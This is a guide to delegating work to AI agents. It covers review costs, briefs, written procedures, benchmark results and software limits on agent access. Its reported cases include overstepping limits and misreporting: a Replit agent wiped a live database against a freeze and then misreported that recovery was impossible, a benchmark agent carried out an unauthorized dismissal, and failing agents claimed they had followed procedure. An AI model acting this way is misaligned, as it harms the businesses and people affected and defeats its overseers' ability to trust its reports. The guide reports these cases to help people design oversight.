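| Invented case | Brief | Review | Redoing rejected work | Missed errors | Average cost | Break-even acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
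| Quick review | 10 min | 20 min | 36 min | not counted | 66 min | 25% |
| Slow review | 10 min | 60 min | 36 min | not counted | 106 min | 58% |
| Quick review with missed errors | 10 min | 20 min | 36 min | 48 min | 114 min | 65% |

Almost all of the saving is gone. People also make errors that nobody catches, so a fair comparison counts only the extra errors that delegation lets through. A company may not know how many errors go uncaught in its agents' work or its staff's. It should at least avoid judging an agent by its acceptance rate alone, because a careless reviewer makes delegation look better by accepting more work in less time. The harm shows up only in the missed errors, which may take months to surface.

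The formula also shows why very short tasks are rarely worth delegating one at a time. Delegating a 20-minute task loses time if briefing and review take 30 minutes, however good the agent is. Short tasks that recur can be worth delegating because the supervisor can reuse most of the brief. Longer tasks offer more time to save, but the acceptance rate tends to fall and review tends to take longer, so medium-length tasks are often the best candidates.

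Real cases are more complicated than the example. A supervisor may correct a bad attempt instead of starting again, or notice the problem after five minutes of review. If a colleague would have reviewed the work anyway, only the extra review time counts. Agents also cost money to run, and for heavy users the cost is no longer small. The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of agent computing a day in October 2026, at list prices.

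The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's attempt to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The agent is cheaper below that budget, and the person is cheaper above it. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, allowing each up to $10,000 a run. It estimated that people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, though it called that figure very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. Two of the models seemed to make progress, but the researchers checked and found only random variation.

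### What goes into a brief?

The formula counts the brief only as 10 minutes of work, but a good brief should also raise the acceptance rate or shorten the review. In *Software Delegation Contracts*, the independent researcher Schmalbach (2026) tested whether it does. He had earlier proposed that people delegate programming work through an explicit "delegation contract" with four elements. The same elements suit other kinds of work, as in this invented brief for the March reconciliation.

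| Element | What it settles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The goal, what is outside it, and what counts as success | Reconcile the March operating account to the ledger. Don't change earlier months. Support every difference with a document or list it as unexplained. |
| Authority | What the agent may read, use and change, and what it must not do | Read the statement, the ledger and the accounts mailbox. Draft entries, but post nothing and send no email. |
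| Work package | The result, and the evidence to hand back with it | Return the reconciliation, the draft entries, the source for each match that needed judgment, and anything you couldn't check. |
| Acceptance context | Who reviews the work, and against what criteria | The controller reviews it by April 10 and will return it if any difference over $500 has neither a document nor an explanation. |

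The authority line lists what the agent may do, but preventing it from doing anything else requires limits on its access. Instructions that stay the same every month belong in a written procedure, so the brief only has to cover what is specific to March.

For the pilot, Schmalbach built a small program of about 600 lines and prepared ten tasks in five families: fixing failing tests, repairing faulty input checks, writing missing tests, tidying code, and updating documentation. Agents using two Anthropic models, a stronger and a weaker one, did each task with two kinds of instructions: an ordinary request like one a competent colleague might write, and a contract that gave the same information with explicit limits and a list of the evidence to return. This gave 30 matched pairs of runs. Four more runs used a stricter contract with a fixed report template, for a total of 64. Hidden tests checked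 whether the work was correct, and three AI reviewers scored each result without being told which instructions the agent had received.

The contract made no difference to whether the work was correct. All 64 runs passed the hidden tests, and no agent changed a file it shouldn't have. But the contract did give reviewers more evidence for judging the work. The average score for sufficient evidence rose from 3.90 to 4.73 out of 5, improving in 22 of the 30 pairs and declining in none.

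| What the agent's report contained | Ordinary request | Contract | Contract with report template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed files, with reasons | 7% | 93% | 100% |
| Known limitations | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Remaining risks | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average length, in characters | 769 | 1,661 | 2,716 |

The row on remaining risks is the most useful one for a supervisor. The ordinary contract didn't ask for a section on these risks, and none of the reports written under it had one. When the template required the section, all four reports included it. These agents mostly supplied the evidence that someone had requested, whereas an employee might mention a worry without being asked. The stronger model gave more evidence unprompted, so requiring it helped the weaker model more.

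Runs under a contract used 13% more tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) and took 38% longer, which on these short tasks meant 45 seconds instead of 33. The agents also did unrequested work, such as writing extra tests, and reviewers sometimes marked them down for it. Schmalbach suggests stating in the contract whether extra work is welcome.

This is weak evidence for a general rule about briefs. The tasks were so easy that a better brief couldn't improve the results, and no agent overstepped under either condition, so the pilot couldn't show whether stating limits helps. All 192 reviews came from AI models in the same family as the agents, and such reviewers may rate a report higher just for having the expected headings. An AI assistant from that family also ran the study, analyzed the results and drafted the paper, following Schmalbach's design. The contract differed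 from the ordinary request in several ways, so the gain can't be attributed to the evidence list alone, though the list is the most likely cause.

Schmalbach also didn't measure how long review takes, which the break-even formula requires. A report twice as long might save a reviewer from searching for the evidence, or it might only give her more to read. A fuller report can also be wrong. In one run with an ordinary request, the agent fixed the fault but reported repairing four failing tests when only two had been failing, and one of the three reviewers didn't flag the mistake. Even so, asking an agent to list its changes, sources and known limitations takes so little effort that most supervisors should do it without waiting for better studies.

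### What does "Intelligent AI Delegation" propose?

Tomašev and colleagues say that delegating a job involves handing over authority and settling who is responsible for the outcome, as well as dividing up the work. They want the arrangement to change with the task and the agent's performance. Their argument draws on organizational theory and earlier computer science, without experiments of their own.

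Their most practical proposal is "contract-first decomposition." Before handing over a task, the delegator asks whether the outcome can be verified precisely. If it is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the delegator splits the task into smaller parts until each can be checked with an available method, and assigns some parts to people. For example, "Make sure the March accounts are right" would become separate tasks, such as matching the accounts to the bank statement and listing invoices without a purchase order.

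The results from Redwood Research and METR support the premise that agents do better where checking is easy, but they don't show that splitting a hard-to-check job into parts produces a better result overall. Someone would still have to review the whole job, because some problems may not be visible in any single part. For instance, every invoice could match its purchase order while the pattern of payments suggests fraud.

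Tomašev and colleagues also recognize that delegation has overheads, and propose a floor below which simple, low-risk tasks skip the full process. This fits the break-even formula, but they don't say where the floor lies. They add that rigorous monitoring may make a person the cheaper choice for high-stakes work.

Several other proposals concern what happens after the work starts. The two sides should agree in advance how often the agent reports and whether anyone monitors the process as well as the result. If part of the job fails in a reversible way, the system can reassign it automatically. If the failure is irreversible and serious, the system should stop or call a person. Agents should also question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, instead of carrying it out and passing the misunderstanding to the next agent. Schmalbach's pilot comes closest to testing these proposals, but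 it examined only whether it helps to spell out the task, the limits and the required evidence. No agent in the pilot had to recover from a failure or challenge a bad instruction.

Tomašev and colleagues would also let agents earn autonomy. A new agent might have a cap on the size of its transactions and compulsory oversight, and both would loosen as its record improved. They note that an agent could game this by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. In an ordinary company, a supervisor could accidentally create the same misleadingly good record by giving an agent only easy accounts, and then trust it with a hard one.

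The most ambitious parts of the paper assume a market in which agents from different owners bid for work. Automatically enforced contracts would set penalties for failure, and cryptographic proofs would let an agent show that it had done a computation correctly without revealing the data. The paper reports no trial of such a market. A company with one reconciliation agent has little use for bidding, but before assigning work, it can decide how to check the result.

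## What written procedures do agents need?

A written procedure, unlike a brief, applies to every piece of work of a given kind. Most companies already have procedures for their staff, but giving these to an agent unchanged can go wrong because they leave out a lot that employees know from experience or find out by asking a colleague.

An accounting manual might say, "Each month, follow up on old outstanding checks and clear any that won't be cashed." An outstanding check is one that the company has written but the bank hasn't paid yet. A bookkeeper knows, or soon finds out, that "old" means about three months at this company and that following up means writing to the payee. She also knows that the company can't just cancel a check and keep the money, because it probably still owes the payee. An agent may know this too from its training, but still read "clear" as an instruction to cancel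 the checks, since canceling them takes them off the list.

### One staff instruction, rewritten for an agent

| Part | Text for the agent |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out why payees haven't cashed their checks, so that the company pays what it owes. An empty list is not the goal. |
| Steps | List every check more than 90 days old at month-end. For each one, look for a replacement payment or a stop-payment order. If you find neither, draft a letter to the payee. |
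| Permitted sources | Use the ledger, the bank's list of paid checks and the current vendor file. Take addresses only from the vendor file, never from an email. |
| Form of the output | Give one row per check, with its number, date, payee and amount, what you found, and a link to the document. Write "not found" if you found nothing. |
| Limits of authority | You may draft letters. Don't send them, cancel or reissue checks, or change the vendor file, whoever asks. |
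| When to stop and escalate | Refer to the controller any check over $1,000, any payee who is an employee, and any request that conflicts with this procedure. Continue with the other checks. |
| Examples | Good: "Replaced by check 1077 on March 3; stop-payment notice attached." Not acceptable: "Probably replaced." |

The new version is more than ten times as long, and most of the added text answers questions a bookkeeper would have asked in her first month. Stating the purpose helps the agent handle cases the steps don't mention.

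A written procedure can prescribe every step or leave some of them to the agent. KPMG, the accounting firm, calls its simpler agents "taskers". It says that a person supplies the steps a tasker must execute, but also that taskers need guidance on what to achieve rather than how. Fixed steps make an agent more predictable, but the FRC warns that a rigid sequence can fail when something unexpected happens. It probably makes sense to fix the order only where it matters. For example, the agent should look for a replacement payment before it drafts a letter, or the company may write to someone it has already paid.

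A model given many tasks at once may miss some, so the FRC suggests splitting complex work into steps with separate prompts. In its board-minutes example, the tool summarizes each meeting, then looks for themes across the meetings, and finally combines the results.

Specifying the form of the output makes gaps visible, and ordinary software can then check some of it, such as whether the figures add up and every row cites a source. The hypothetical firm in the FRC's example also instructs its tool to include any matter whose relevance is unclear, which treats omitting a relevant matter as a worse mistake than including an irrelevant one. An instruction like this is easy to leave out of a written procedure, because new staff usually learn which mistake is worse from a manager's reactions.

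Stopping rules work best when they are based on amounts, names or events that the agent can look up. An agent can follow "refer any check over $1,000" without the sense of what is normal that "ask if anything looks odd" requires. Examples can convey standards that are hard to state as rules, such as how much evidence is enough. The FRC's hypothetical firm includes sample outputs in its prompts for the board-minutes and contract tools.

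### Three faults in instructions

The FRC describes three faults in what people tell a tool, and says that prompts written in advance by designers carry the same risks.

An instruction is incorrect if it doesn't match the purpose of the work or contradicts itself. In the FRC's example, an auditor has a tool compare a company's controls with set criteria, one control at a time, and combine the results into an overall evaluation. The instructions don't include looking for weaknesses that several controls share, so the tool may rate the whole system too highly even if it follows them exactly.

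Ambiguous instructions leave too much open to interpretation. If an auditor only asks a tool to summarize a complex document, the tool may shorten every part by about the same amount, even though some parts matter far more to the audit.

The instruction can also rely on background material that is wrong, misleading or incomplete. The FRC gives the example of an auditor who uploads last year's memo as context. Some of the memo is outdated, which affects what the tool treats as important, and the output leaves out things the auditor needed.

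A careful colleague can find some incorrect instructions by reading them. Ambiguity is harder for the writer to notice because she knows what she meant. Running the agent several times on the same case can help reveal it, since different answers may mean the wording is unclear, though a model's answers also vary by chance. Putting an expiry date on every reference document takes little effort and helps guard against outdated background information. These checks matter more for a standing procedure than for a brief, because a fault in the procedure recurs every month until somebody notices.

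### Who should write the procedure?

A company can let each supervisor write her own prompts or have specialists write them for everyone. According to the FRC, central control generally reduces risk more, because specialists can write the prompts and the firm can test them in advance. But no library of prompts can cover everything staff might want to ask.

The FRC lists eight factors that may lead a firm to prescribe when or how staff use a tool. Designers may have built the tool for one specific use, or a bad output might put the audit at significant risk. Testing may show that staff's own prompts produce materially worse results than those of professional prompt writers, or that performance is sensitive to changes in wording, settings or use. The firm may also have tested only a few prompts and uses. A pilot may show that teams use the tool inconsistently or in the wrong situations. Reviewers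 may not reliably catch bad outputs, or may need particular skills or steps to do so.

A reconciliation is a good candidate for a central procedure under these factors because it has one purpose, an error can hide theft, and a reviewer can easily miss a wrong explanation.

KPMG Australia largely centralized the instructions for a less repetitive job. According to TechRadar's *Think your ChatGPT queries are long?*, which draws on reporting by The Register, a dedicated team spent months writing a 100-page prompt for the firm's AI tax agent. The team first gathered tax advice that partners had written, much of it scattered across laptops, and combined it with the Australian tax code as material for the agent to search. The agent asks for several inputs, seeks guidance from human experts and drafts a 25-page document. KPMG lets only licensed human tax agents operate it.

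CFO Brew's *KPMG creates an AI agent that does taxes* (2025) quotes the firm's chief digital officer, John Munnelly, as saying that the agent produces in a day a first draft that used to take his team about two weeks. This is the firm's own claim, and it doesn't include how many errors the drafts contain or how long a human tax agent spends checking them. TechRadar adds that KPMG finds the precise benefits hard to measure.

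Test results for tax work are less encouraging. Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes a benchmark of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files in total. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, reaches the 95% pass mark in only 10.8% of attempts. Surge AI sells training data to AI developers, so it has some commercial interest in tests being hard, and it didn't test KPMG's agent. Still, the low pass rate is a reason to treat the agent's work as only a "first draft".

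Many other procedures for agents don't come from a central team. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, people publish "skill" files, each with a description of a task, guidance on when an agent should use the file, and full instructions. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) started with 3.8 million of these files, collected in July 2026. They kept 887,568 after removing duplicates, files they couldn't retrieve, and files that lacked instructions, had very short descriptions, weren't in English or were unrelated to work.

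Lee and colleagues wanted to know whose work people are turning into procedures. They used a language model to convert each file's description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and did the same for 17,951 task statements from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. They then calculated each task's average similarity to the files and weighted the tasks by their importance to each of 748 occupations.

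Computer programmers scored highest, at 0.191, and management analysts and technical writers were also near the top. Oral and maxillofacial surgeons scored lowest, at 0.041. Scores rose with pay in occupations that require a bachelor's degree or less, but fell with pay in those that require a master's degree or more. A separate collection of about 53,000 skills gave similar results.

Lee and colleagues suggest that highly paid experts may rely on judgment that nobody can specify in advance, or may be able to write their work down but prefer not to, because they have reasons to control how fast they do it. The paper's data can't show which explanation is right. If the first is, some expert work can't be written as a procedure of any length.

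The index is also cruder than it looks, because averaging over all the files amounts to comparing each task with one average file. Even a task with a thousand excellent files of its own can score low if those files are unlike the rest. People who publish on GitHub are more technical than most workers, and the study covers only what people have asked agents to do, not whether the agents do it.

### Changing the procedure, or the model under it

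Someone has to be responsible for the wording of a written procedure. In the FRC's board-minutes example, auditors must use the prewritten prompts, and an auditor who wants to change one consults a central technical team. In a smaller company, anyone could propose a change and the agent's owner could approve it, but the agent shouldn't approve its own changes. Some developers have their agents log mistakes in a file for next time. This is convenient, but a wrong lesson becomes a standing rule unless a person reads the file.

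Before a new version goes live, the company can run it and the old version on the same past cases and compare the results. The FRC suggests testing ordinary, unusual, and diverse cases, as well as cases aimed at known weaknesses. The test cases for the outstanding checks might include a check the company has already replaced, a check to an employee, and an email asking the agent to reissue a payment to a new address.

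These tests should check the agent's actions as well as its answer. *MANTRA* (2026) automates part of the job by turning a written manual and a description of the agent's tools into compliance tests that software can grade. Asking another model to do the grading is riskier. Kutomanov's review *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites work by Harada and colleagues on answers that had to follow ten instructions at once. A judge model gave a success rate of 65.7%, while a program gave 21.3%.

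For each version of a procedure, a company should record the date, who wrote it, who approved it, the reason for the change and the test results. Each finished piece of work should carry the version number and the name of the model. If someone finds a fault in June, the reviewer can then see which months it affected.

The record should include the model's name because an agent can behave differently under a new model even if the procedure hasn't changed. The FRC notes that a vendor or the firm may update a model periodically, and recommends controlling whether and how updates reach the tool. It lists a material update among the reasons to recertify a tool.

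Updating an agent's model can make it worse at following written procedures. *HANDBOOK.md* (Panavas, Minus and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work under long company handbooks. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash passed 11.2% of its 260 attempts (about 29), while the newer Gemini 3.6 Flash passed 5.0% of its 260 (13), with the same handbooks, tools and level of reasoning effort. *SOP-Bench* (2025) tested agents on more than 2,000 tasks based on procedures written by experts in 12 business domains. In one of its two agent designs, Anthropic's Claude 4 models beat the later Claude 4.5 models. New models usually do better overall, so there's little reason to avoid updates, but a company should rerun its own tests before accepting one.

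### How reliably do agents follow written procedures?

*HANDBOOK.md* is the closest test of the situation in this section. Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI built 65 tasks set in ten fictional companies, covering finance, HR, insurance, logistics and medical billing. Each task came with a handbook of 20 to 124 pages, the company's files, and mock services such as email and chat. The requests were ordinary, such as dealing with the day's unread email according to the handbook. The researchers changed the approval limits, named authorities and other details for each task so a model couldn't rely on a handbook it had seen before.

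Software checked about 13 criteria per task, and more than a quarter of them covered things the agent must not do. An attempt passed only if it met every criterion. The best model, Claude Fable 5, passed 36.2% of attempts, and the best model from any other company passed 23.5%. Allowing one missed criterion roughly doubled the top models' scores, so agents often did most of the job correctly. But the requirement they missed was often a control, such as an approval or a hold.

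In one HR task, the handbook allowed only two named people to authorize an involuntary termination. A vice president who wasn't one of them emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. GPT-5.5 carried out the dismissal in every attempt the researchers examined. In one attempt, it searched for authorization from the two named people, found none, and dismissed the employee anyway.

In a finance task, any unresolved item over $5,000 needed a manager's approval, but a junior analyst had approved his own $7,500 expense. Claude Opus 4.8 found the approval and looked up who had posted it, then confused the analyst with the controller and cleared the item. In a pharmacy task, Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a lab result that was one day too old. It never opened the result but reported that it had followed the procedure strictly. Nearly every failed attempt ended with a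 similar claim.

Meeting every criterion is hard, and human staff would probably miss some too. The agents were also instructed not to ask for clarification, although in several tasks the right answer was to stop and notify someone. The scores are from July 2026, and current agents may already score higher, since the best score a month earlier was 21.9%.

Having many rules is a problem in itself. Kutomanov describes a 2025 test by Jaroslawicz and colleagues in which 20 models had to write a business report containing up to 500 required words. With 500, even the best model included only 68%, and most of the errors were omissions. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) varied the number of rules from 10 to 160. According to Kutomanov's summary, once there were 80 rules, almost every answer from each of the five models broke at least one, however the researchers laid out the rules.

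Small failure rates add up across rules, as they do across the steps of a long task. If a model follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will follow all of them in fewer than 2% of its answers. Rules can also interfere with one another. In *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), two models kept to a limit on characters per line 99% and 97% of the time when that was the only instruction. With five others added, the rates fell to 20% and 2%. Those models are now old, and characters are hard for a language model to count.

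Company procedures also contain many conditions ("if the payee is an employee, refer it"), which seem especially hard for agents to follow. Kutomanov cites AgentIF, a test that uses instructions from real agent applications. The best model fully followed fewer than 30% of the instructions, and models did worst with complex structures and descriptions of tools.

In experiments by Mittal that Kutomanov reviews, repeating an instruction at the end of the prompt often restored compliance to between 90% and 100%. So it's worth giving the agent the relevant part of the procedure again at each stage of a long job.

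Dividing the job among several agents is riskier. In *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), an orchestrator assigns parts of a bank's case to other agents and sees only their written reports. Dividing the work this way reduced compliance with the bank's policy, though the study used two older models. One likely reason is that an agent's report can omit the fact that would have triggered a rule. A procedure for several agents should therefore specify what each report must contain.

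### What written rules can't enforce

A written rule can influence what an agent does but can't prevent any action. Panavas and colleagues conclude that current models treat a handbook as one more source of information, which influences them less as the job goes on and other messages compete with it. The agents that failed had usually found the handbook and often quoted it. More reasoning effort raised some models' scores by two or three points, but it didn't improve GPT-5.5's score and it lowered that of GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

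Adding a rule after each failure makes the procedure longer, and failures can happen even when a rule already covers them. The HR handbook, for example, already named the only two people who could authorize a dismissal. A company should probably still write that the handbook outranks any email.

Asking the agent for evidence that it followed the procedure is better than asking it to confirm that it did. Confirmation achieves little, because many failed attempts ended with that assurance. If the agent has to attach the approval message with the sender's name and job title, a reviewer can see when an analyst has approved his own expense.

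Panavas and colleagues recommend enforcing the most important rules in software outside the model, which blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent concludes. A company that doesn't want its agent to cancel checks can give it no way to cancel them. Software can also enforce the $1,000 limit, but it can't easily decide whether "replaced by check 1077" is the right explanation, so somebody still has to review the explanation.

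## How is an agent's access limited?

To rule out an action, a company has to leave the agent with no means of taking it, because forbidding the action in a brief or a written procedure doesn't remove the agent's ability to take it.

This is possible because a language model only produces text. To refund a customer, the model writes a request such as "refund $32 on order 5512", and ordinary software passes it to the payment system. That software can first check which agent sent the request and whether that agent is allowed to issue refunds. If it isn't, the request fails, no matter how strongly the model's reasoning favored the refund.

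In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin relied on instructions to limit a coding agent he was testing from the company Replit. According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent had a file of instructions to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent still ran a command that wiped the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. The app was only a demo, but Lemkin put his loss at about 100 hours of work.

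The command could do this because Replit used the same database for previewing, testing and running an app. After the deletion, the company began separating test databases from live ones automatically. It also improved its tools for restoring data and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation is probably the most important change, since an agent that can reach only a test database can't delete live data, even if it ignores every instruction.

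Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends firm limits of this kind in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework advises companies to block a tool with access controls instead of prompting the agent not to use it, and to add monitoring or human review where they can't set a firm limit. It also distinguishes an agent's "action-space" (what its tools and permissions let it do) from its autonomy (how freely it decides what to do). A company can therefore let an agent choose its own approach and still keep the possible damage small by giving it few tools.

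### A separate identity

An online shop might use an agent to answer customers and issue refunds. The quickest way to set up the agent is to give it a customer service employee's login. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says this practice has become common. *Back to the Future*, a NIST publication by two of its staff, warns that shared logins leave gaps in accountability.

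If an agent at a shop used an employee's login, the payment system would record every refund under her name, so nobody could tell later whether she or the agent had issued it. The agent could also reach everything she can, perhaps including her email. The shop couldn't shut the agent out without shutting her out too. Giving several agents one shared account is little better. KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that shared service accounts, which are logins for programs instead of people, weaken the record of who did what.

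IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity and tying it to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The record should also show whether the agent was acting independently or on behalf of a particular user. Existing standards cover much of this. OAuth 2.0, for example, lets someone grant a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. According to IMDA, today's systems work less well for agents that serve several people with different permissions or that start other agents.

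### Least privilege, reading and writing

Least privilege is the rule that a worker or program gets only the access its task requires. The refund agent needs order histories and the refund policy, but not supplier contracts. IMDA gives the example of a coding assistant that may not need to search the web if it already has current documentation. Companies can also divide work among agents by function, so that the one answering IT questions can't open personnel files.

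This is harder to apply to an agent than to a matching script, because nobody knows in advance exactly which steps the agent will take. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft NIST concept paper, ask how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable. They don't answer the question. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the conference program for Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, offers a summary of the comments but still lists a draft project description as a future step. (The page now uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper had "AI".)

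A company can start by giving the agent only the access mentioned in the written procedure and logging every request the software refuses. The agent's owner can then decide whether the agent needs the access it was refused. The agent will fail more often at first, but the owner will know why it has each permission.

Read-only access is safer than write access because the agent can't alter records, but it can still leak what it reads. Booth and colleagues also warn that when an agent combines data from several sources, the answer can be more sensitive than any one of them. Software then has to check whether the person asking is allowed to see the combined answer.

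Companies can test such boundaries before launch. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering used seven user accounts and four areas of data to test an agent at a Singapore property developer. Knovel checked, for example, whether someone with access only to property data could get a hotel's revenue from the agent.

Some agents operate a screen by clicking and typing, as a person would. Limiting their tools achieves little, because a browser alone can open almost anything. David Lee Kuo Chuen, a business professor, recommends running such agents in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with a list of permitted sites and alerts when they go outside that list. His advice appears in INTHEBLACK, the magazine of the accounting body CPA Australia.

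### Spending limits and expiring credentials

Suppose the refund agent may pay back up to $50 on each order. This limits the cost of one mistake but not of a thousand. An agent that issued a $50 refund every five seconds would pay out $36,000 in an hour, if enough orders qualified. A cap on its daily total solves this:

maximum loss = daily cap × days until someone notices.

With a daily cap of $2,000, a fault that nobody notices over a weekend costs at most $4,000. A company that checks on its agent less often therefore needs a lower cap.

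Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses a ceiling like this for payroll. Before each monthly run, its human resources director specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the most the agent may transfer in total. The authority covers only that run. Separate protected hardware checks every action against these terms and blocks anything outside them. It also keeps salaries and bank account numbers away from the agent, which receives only reference codes. Terminal 3 supplied this account to IMDA and doesn't say how often the hardware has blocked anything.

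Setting an expiry on an agent's access matters as much as limiting its extent. A program shows that it has access by presenting a credential, such as a password or an API key (a string of characters that works like a password for software). NIST says long-lived keys are often the fastest way to get an agent running. But anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A credential that works only for the payment system and expires after an hour is much less useful to a thief. Expiry also ensures that an abandoned agent loses its access even if everyone has forgotten about it.

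### Approval before an action that is hard to undo

When an action is too risky for an agent to take alone but too useful to rule out, the software can hold the agent's request until a person approves it. IMDA suggests requiring approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible ones such as payments and permanent deletions, and anything unusual, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work. Users can also set their own conditions for approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

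The software has to enforce the approval. Lemkin's instruction file required permission, but the agent could carry out the command without it. The approval should also cover one exact action. If an employee approves a $180 refund and the agent then changes the amount, the software should ask her again. When no approver is available, IMDA recommends refusing the action by default.

An approval request should be short and make the risk clear. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language. In one example, the agent explains that a command will make a compressed backup of a database and leave the original unchanged. This helps people who can't read the command, but they depend on the agent's description being right. If an agent asks for approval too often, people start granting it without reading the requests.

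### Logs, a stop switch and a way back

A log should record what the agent did, when, under which identity and with whose approval. The software around the agent has to write the log, because the agent's own account isn't reliable enough. Lemkin said that before Replit's agent deleted the database, it had produced false reports about how well his system was working. IMDA says companies should make logs impossible to delete and should start by logging high-risk actions, such as payments and changes to records. It also cautions that the reasoning a model writes down may not explain its actions faithfully. The log of a refund is therefore better evidence of the amount than of the agent's reasons for issuing it.

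Stopping an agent shouldn't depend on its cooperation either. A company that gives each agent its own identity can cancel one agent's credentials, and that agent's next request will fail. Software can also do this automatically when a measure passes a threshold, such as five times the usual number of refunds in an hour. KPMG calls this kind of software a circuit breaker. Somebody should also check what the agent left unfinished, such as a refund it paid but never recorded.

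Undoing an agent's actions takes preparation. Lemkin got his data back because a backup existed. A shop can't easily recall money from a customer's card, but it can hold the agent's refunds for an hour before sending them to the bank, so the owner has time to cancel a bad batch.

### An inventory in which every agent has an owner

None of this helps with an agent the company doesn't know it has. KPMG warns that when staff across a company can create agents, it becomes hard to keep a complete list and to establish who is accountable for each. It recommends a central inventory showing each agent's owner and risk classification. IMDA also proposes issuing every agent's identity from one central system, so that a forgotten agent appears on the list with its permissions.

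Lee suggests recording each finance agent's identity, human sponsor, permitted purpose, financial limit, approved tools and expiry date, along with a way to revoke its authority. The expiry date is easy to overlook, but if the sponsor must renew the agent every six months, an agent whose sponsor has left the company will eventually stop.

Vendors also add agents to software that a company already uses. KPMG says the standard reports on a vendor's controls may not address the risks of these agents. The drug company MSD deals with this by confining vendors' agents to their own products by default, so an agent in one system can't act on data in another.

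### The refund agent in full

A company has to decide which limits apply to which actions. Dayos, a Singapore automation company, did this for its internal IT requests by asking how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a sample. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the fix. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

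This is Dayos's own account, and it gives no error rates. It also puts password resets in the first group as fully reversible, which is debatable because the company can reset the password again but can't undo what someone saw in the meantime.

The same questions give the following permissions for the refund agent. All the figures are invented.

| Kind of access | What it covers | What the software does |
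|---|---|---|
| Read | The current customer's orders, deliveries and past refunds, and the refund policy | Returns no other customer's records and no card numbers |
| Draft | Refund requests for a person to decide, with the evidence attached | Saves them under the agent's own identity |
| Do alone | Answer questions; refund up to $50 in total per order, within 30 days of delivery | Checks the amount and date, pays only to the original card, and stops at $2,000 a day |
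| Do with approval | Refunds from $50 to $500, refunds on older orders, and a second refund to the same customer within 90 days | Holds the payment until a named employee approves it |
| Never | Refunds over $500, payments to a different card, and changes to customer details or to its own limits | Gives the agent no function for these |

A customer writes that a $32 mug arrived broken. The agent finds the order, sees that the courier delivered it last week and requests a refund. The payment system checks the amount, the date and the daily total, then pays. Nobody else is involved, but the refund appears in the log.

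Another customer wants to return a $180 coat. The agent drafts a request with the order, the customer's photo and the relevant part of the policy. An employee reads and approves the request, and the software pays exactly $180. A third customer has closed her bank account and wants her refund on a different card. The agent has no function for that, so it passes her to a person. She may have to wait until the next morning for an answer that an experienced employee could have given in two minutes.

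The agent can still make mistakes within these limits, such as refunding a mug that the customer broke herself. It can also write to a customer that $300 is on its way when it can't pay that amount. The shop can have the payment system send all refund confirmations, but keeping the agent from making promises in conversation depends mostly on instructing it not to. Before launch, the shop should ask the agent to take each forbidden action and confirm that the software blocks it, as IMDA also recommends in its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source agent.

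### Why employees can have wider access

Many companies give employees far more access than this. A customer service employee at a small shop may be able to refund any order and open any customer's record. She could misuse this access, but she would probably think it wrong, her colleagues would disapprove and she could lose her job. She also leaves most of it unused, and it wouldn't occur to her to export the whole customer list to answer one complaint.

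Unlike an employee, an agent has no job to lose. Its training may give it something like norms, but the HR agent that carried out an unauthorized dismissal shows how unreliable they can be. NIST adds that agents may try several routes to a goal and use tools or data that nobody expected, sometimes causing serious damage. An agent may therefore do harm with access that was harmless for years because nobody thought of using it.

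IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves. This is a sensible maximum but usually a poor starting point, because the company chose that access for a person whom it could also trust, train and dismiss. Companies restrict employees too, most strictly where they handle money. But tight restrictions can make people feel distrusted and make their work tedious, while with an agent the only drawback is lost time.

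### Two disputed cases at Amazon

In December 2025, an outage hit AWS Cost Explorer, a service that shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The Financial Times reported that it lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Futurism's *Internal Saboteur* reports that employees told the newspaper the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that in this outage and an earlier one, the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

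Amazon blames user error, specifically a role with the wrong permissions. It says the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions, and that the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The two sides disagree about whether to blame AI, but both describe access that was too broad, and narrower permissions would have helped whether a person or an agent made the change.

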